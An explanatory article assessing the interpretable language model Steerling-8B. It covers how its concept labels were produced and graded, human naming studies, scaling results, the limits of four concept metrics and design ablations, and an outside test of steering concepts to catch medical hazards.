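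Mistral also graded the labels on a scale where 1 means the concept is absent, 2 means it is weakly present and 5 means it is central. Labels derived from Mistral's own tags averaged 3.50, and the annotator's labels on new passages averaged 2.94. On samples of 50 passages, people scored the tags and the labels derived from them about 0.4 higher than Mistral did.

These grades cover only the concepts that Atlas assigned, so they don't show how many it missed. The annotator can assign only a limited number of concepts per passage, which makes omissions likely in dense text. The concept loss treats every unassigned concept as absent, so it penalises Steerling-8B for reporting a concept that the much smaller annotator missed.

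### What people checked

Guide Labs also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine people, shown only these lists, suggested a name for each and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. They rated 55% of the lists they saw as recognisable, 27% as borderline and 17% as incoherent. Agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

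Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, Atlas's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less, so the raters weren't approving every plausible name.

The comparison slightly favours Atlas, because Mistral named each cluster from 50 to 100 tags, whereas the participants saw only the word lists. The study covers only about one concept in a thousand, and Guide Labs acknowledges that it doesn't validate concepts individually.

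More importantly, the raters judged names against word lists, not against passages or Steerling-8B's scores. If the annotator recognised only half of the passages about tumours, the words in the recognised passages might still include "biopsy" and "oncologist", so "tumour diagnosis" would get a high rating. The study supports the claim that Atlas's names are understandable, but it can't show that the labels are correct or that the model uses the concepts as their names suggest.

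### What happened as the models grew

To measure the effect of scale, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares small models with and without the concept module. Some are autoregressive models, which predict text from left to right, and others are diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in hidden tokens. The small models with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁰ computing operations, a 31-fold range. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times as much as the largest of these. Guide Labs describes the full range as three orders of magnitude, but Steerling-8B is the only model with concepts above 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations.

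The concept module's effect on loss did not appear to worsen with scale. For autoregressive models, the best achievable loss fell in proportion to C^−0.070 with the module and C^−0.060 without it, where C is compute. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.072 and −0.053. Loss therefore fell slightly faster with the module, though partly because the module put the smallest models at a large disadvantage. It accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B.

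Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six other open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, had averages between 48.2% and 67.3%. Guide Labs did not compare Steerling-8B with a model of the same size trained on the same data without concepts.

Guide Labs tracked the concepts with four measurements and used the small models to forecast Steerling-8B's results:

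| Measurement | What it measures | Better if | Forecast | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Disagreement between passage scores and the annotator's labels | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Linear relationship between the known and unknown parts | Lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Share of the logit from known and unknown concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs | Higher | 0.92 | 0.88 |
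| Concept alignment | Mistral's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a concept's name fits the tokens its vector favours most | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four measures improved with compute in both kinds of small model, although the fitted curves explained only 50% to 73% of the variation. The developers argue from this that meanings become clearer with scale. Concept alignment is their strongest evidence, because no loss in the main training run directly rewards a vector for favouring words that match its name.

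However, most of the gain in alignment seems to come early. In a separate experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached about 3.7 after at most 30 billion tokens. Steerling-8B reached 3.77 with more than five times as many parameters and at least 45 times as many tokens.

Training one model for longer also had less favourable effects than training a larger one. During Steerling-8B's main run, alignment rose to nearly 4 in the first third, then fell to 3.73. Concept loss fell early, then rose slowly, and independence loss rose sharply in the final third. Guide Labs attributes the rise in independence loss to hiding more of the text and feeding in fewer correct concepts. Those changes happened as training continued, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of longer training.

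### Would the measurements reveal a false concept?

A falling concept loss isn't evidence against labeling errors, because copying the annotator's mistakes also lowers it. Its size is also hard to interpret, because nearly every concept is absent from any given passage. Suppose each passage has 8 labels, about as many as the annotator assigned to the new passages that Mistral graded. A head that ignored the text and gave all 33,732 concepts the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have an average loss of about 0.0022 per concept. Steerling-8B's loss is 0.002, which appears from its size to be an average per concept. The downward trend may still show improvement, but a loss of 0.002 doesn't by itself show that the head detects concepts well.

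Independence loss tests whether the unknown part repeats the known part. If a "sports" score also contains information about gender and the unknown part doesn't, the loss can be zero even though gender has leaked into the score. The loss also depends on the size of the numbers, so halving every value in the unknown part divides the loss by four without making the two parts any less related.

Concept contribution counts named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts contribute 1 to a logit, the unnamed ones 8 and the residual 1, concept contribution is 0.9, although only a tenth of the total comes from concepts whose names the user can read. Leakage could even raise concept contribution, because a concept score that carries more information about the next word can contribute more to predicting it.

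Concept alignment is the only one of the four that compares a concept with its name. It would detect a shift if the "tumour diagnosis" vector began to favour words about football. But it examines the vector, not the passages that score highly. The vector could favour the right words while its score missed every case the annotator missed, or also encoded the writer's gender. Mistral is also the judge here, so it may mark its own errors as correct. An average over many concepts can also hide serious failures in a few.

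Leakage measures for image models compare the information in the scores with the information in the labels. Guide Labs discusses leakage as a risk, but none of its four measurements makes this comparison, so leakage could rise with scale without being noticed.

### Which parts of the design protect the concepts

Guide Labs tested several design choices by changing one at a time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In HellaSwag, one of the language tests, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.

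| Change | Effect on concepts | Effect on language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the residual | Contribution becomes 1 by definition | HellaSwag falls from about 36% to 31%, and language loss is much higher |
| Use five unknown concepts per known one instead of three | None measured | No gain |
| Compress the unknown concepts' vectors | Contribution falls from about 0.90 to 0.80 | None measured |
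| Reduce the feeding of correct known concepts to zero instead of 50% | Alignment stalls near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7 | None measured |
| Reduce the feeding of correct values for the unknown part to zero instead of 50% | Contribution rises slightly | Slightly worse |

The residual matters more than some of Guide Labs' descriptions suggest. It accounts for about 12% of the measured contributions in Steerling-8B, and removing it from the smaller model caused lasting harm. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a module that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", and the company's software documentation calls the residual a "small correction term".

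Some of the unknown concepts may also be understandable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies some that respond to British spelling, typing errors or broken characters. But people named these concepts after training, so no concept labels fixed their meanings during training.

The experiment on feeding in correct concepts bears most directly on optimization pressure. Without the correct concepts, language ability was the same, but the concepts' vectors matched their names much less well. Leakage may explain this, or the head's early scores may be unreliable, so that each vector learns from passages where its concept is absent. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

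Steerling-8B's mid-training gives a more encouraging result. Guide Labs gradually stopped feeding in correct concepts during this 150-billion-token stage, yet alignment rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.77. The vectors may no longer need correct concepts fed in once they have formed.

Several other things changed at the same time, though. One was a new loss, used in four short phases, that trained the model to produce a concept's characteristic words when engineers added the concept's vector to the model's internal values. This new loss rewards something close to what the alignment rating measures, so the later rating is weaker evidence that names and vectors match without being trained to match. Guide Labs also switched off the concept loss during those phases.

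### Training after the measurements

The four measurements describe Steerling-8B at the end of mid-training. The June 2026 version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* states that training then ends with supervised finetuning, in which a model learns from example answers. It presents concept-based rewards as a future possibility and doesn't repeat the measurements after finetuning. An expanded version from August adds a section on training after this stage.

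The June results therefore give no evidence about whether the concepts keep their meanings under reinforcement learning. They also don't describe the model that customers use. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a commercial platform that runs on a version of Steerling-8B finetuned to follow instructions.

### Other models and an outside test

Few other language models allow a comparison at this scale. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. Sun and colleagues' concept bottleneck large language models (2025) have much narrower lists of concepts. According to Guide Labs, the team used ChatGPT to define concepts for specific collections of reviews and news articles, with concepts such as world, sport, business and technology for the news. People can check such broad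 categories against an article fairly easily, but the categories can't describe most of what a general language model writes. Backpack language models (2023) give each word several learned vectors for different senses, but those vectors have no names that could be wrong.

Outside researchers have tested whether changing Steerling-8B's concept scores corrects its mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave the model 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed attention. The model recognised only 51 of these hazards. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts whose scores differed most between recognised and missed hazards of the same kind, then set those scores to various values.

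They tested these changes on 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor. Steerling-8B had originally missed 85 of them and recognised 47.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Set the 20 hazard-related concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Set random concepts to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Setting the hazard-related concepts to zero also worked better than raising them to any fixed value Basu and colleagues tried. We would expect the opposite if high scores helped the model recognise danger.

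This is a warning for anyone who plans to correct the model through its concepts, but it isn't a direct test of the concepts' names. Basu and colleagues chose concepts by how their scores varied, not by their names. They describe the whole library as medical, whereas Atlas places only about 8% of its concepts in medicine. Guide Labs released a base model that wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it may have handled the task poorly for reasons unrelated to its concepts. Random variation in its answers may also explain some of the changes, because Basu and colleagues specify deterministic text generation only for experiments on another model.
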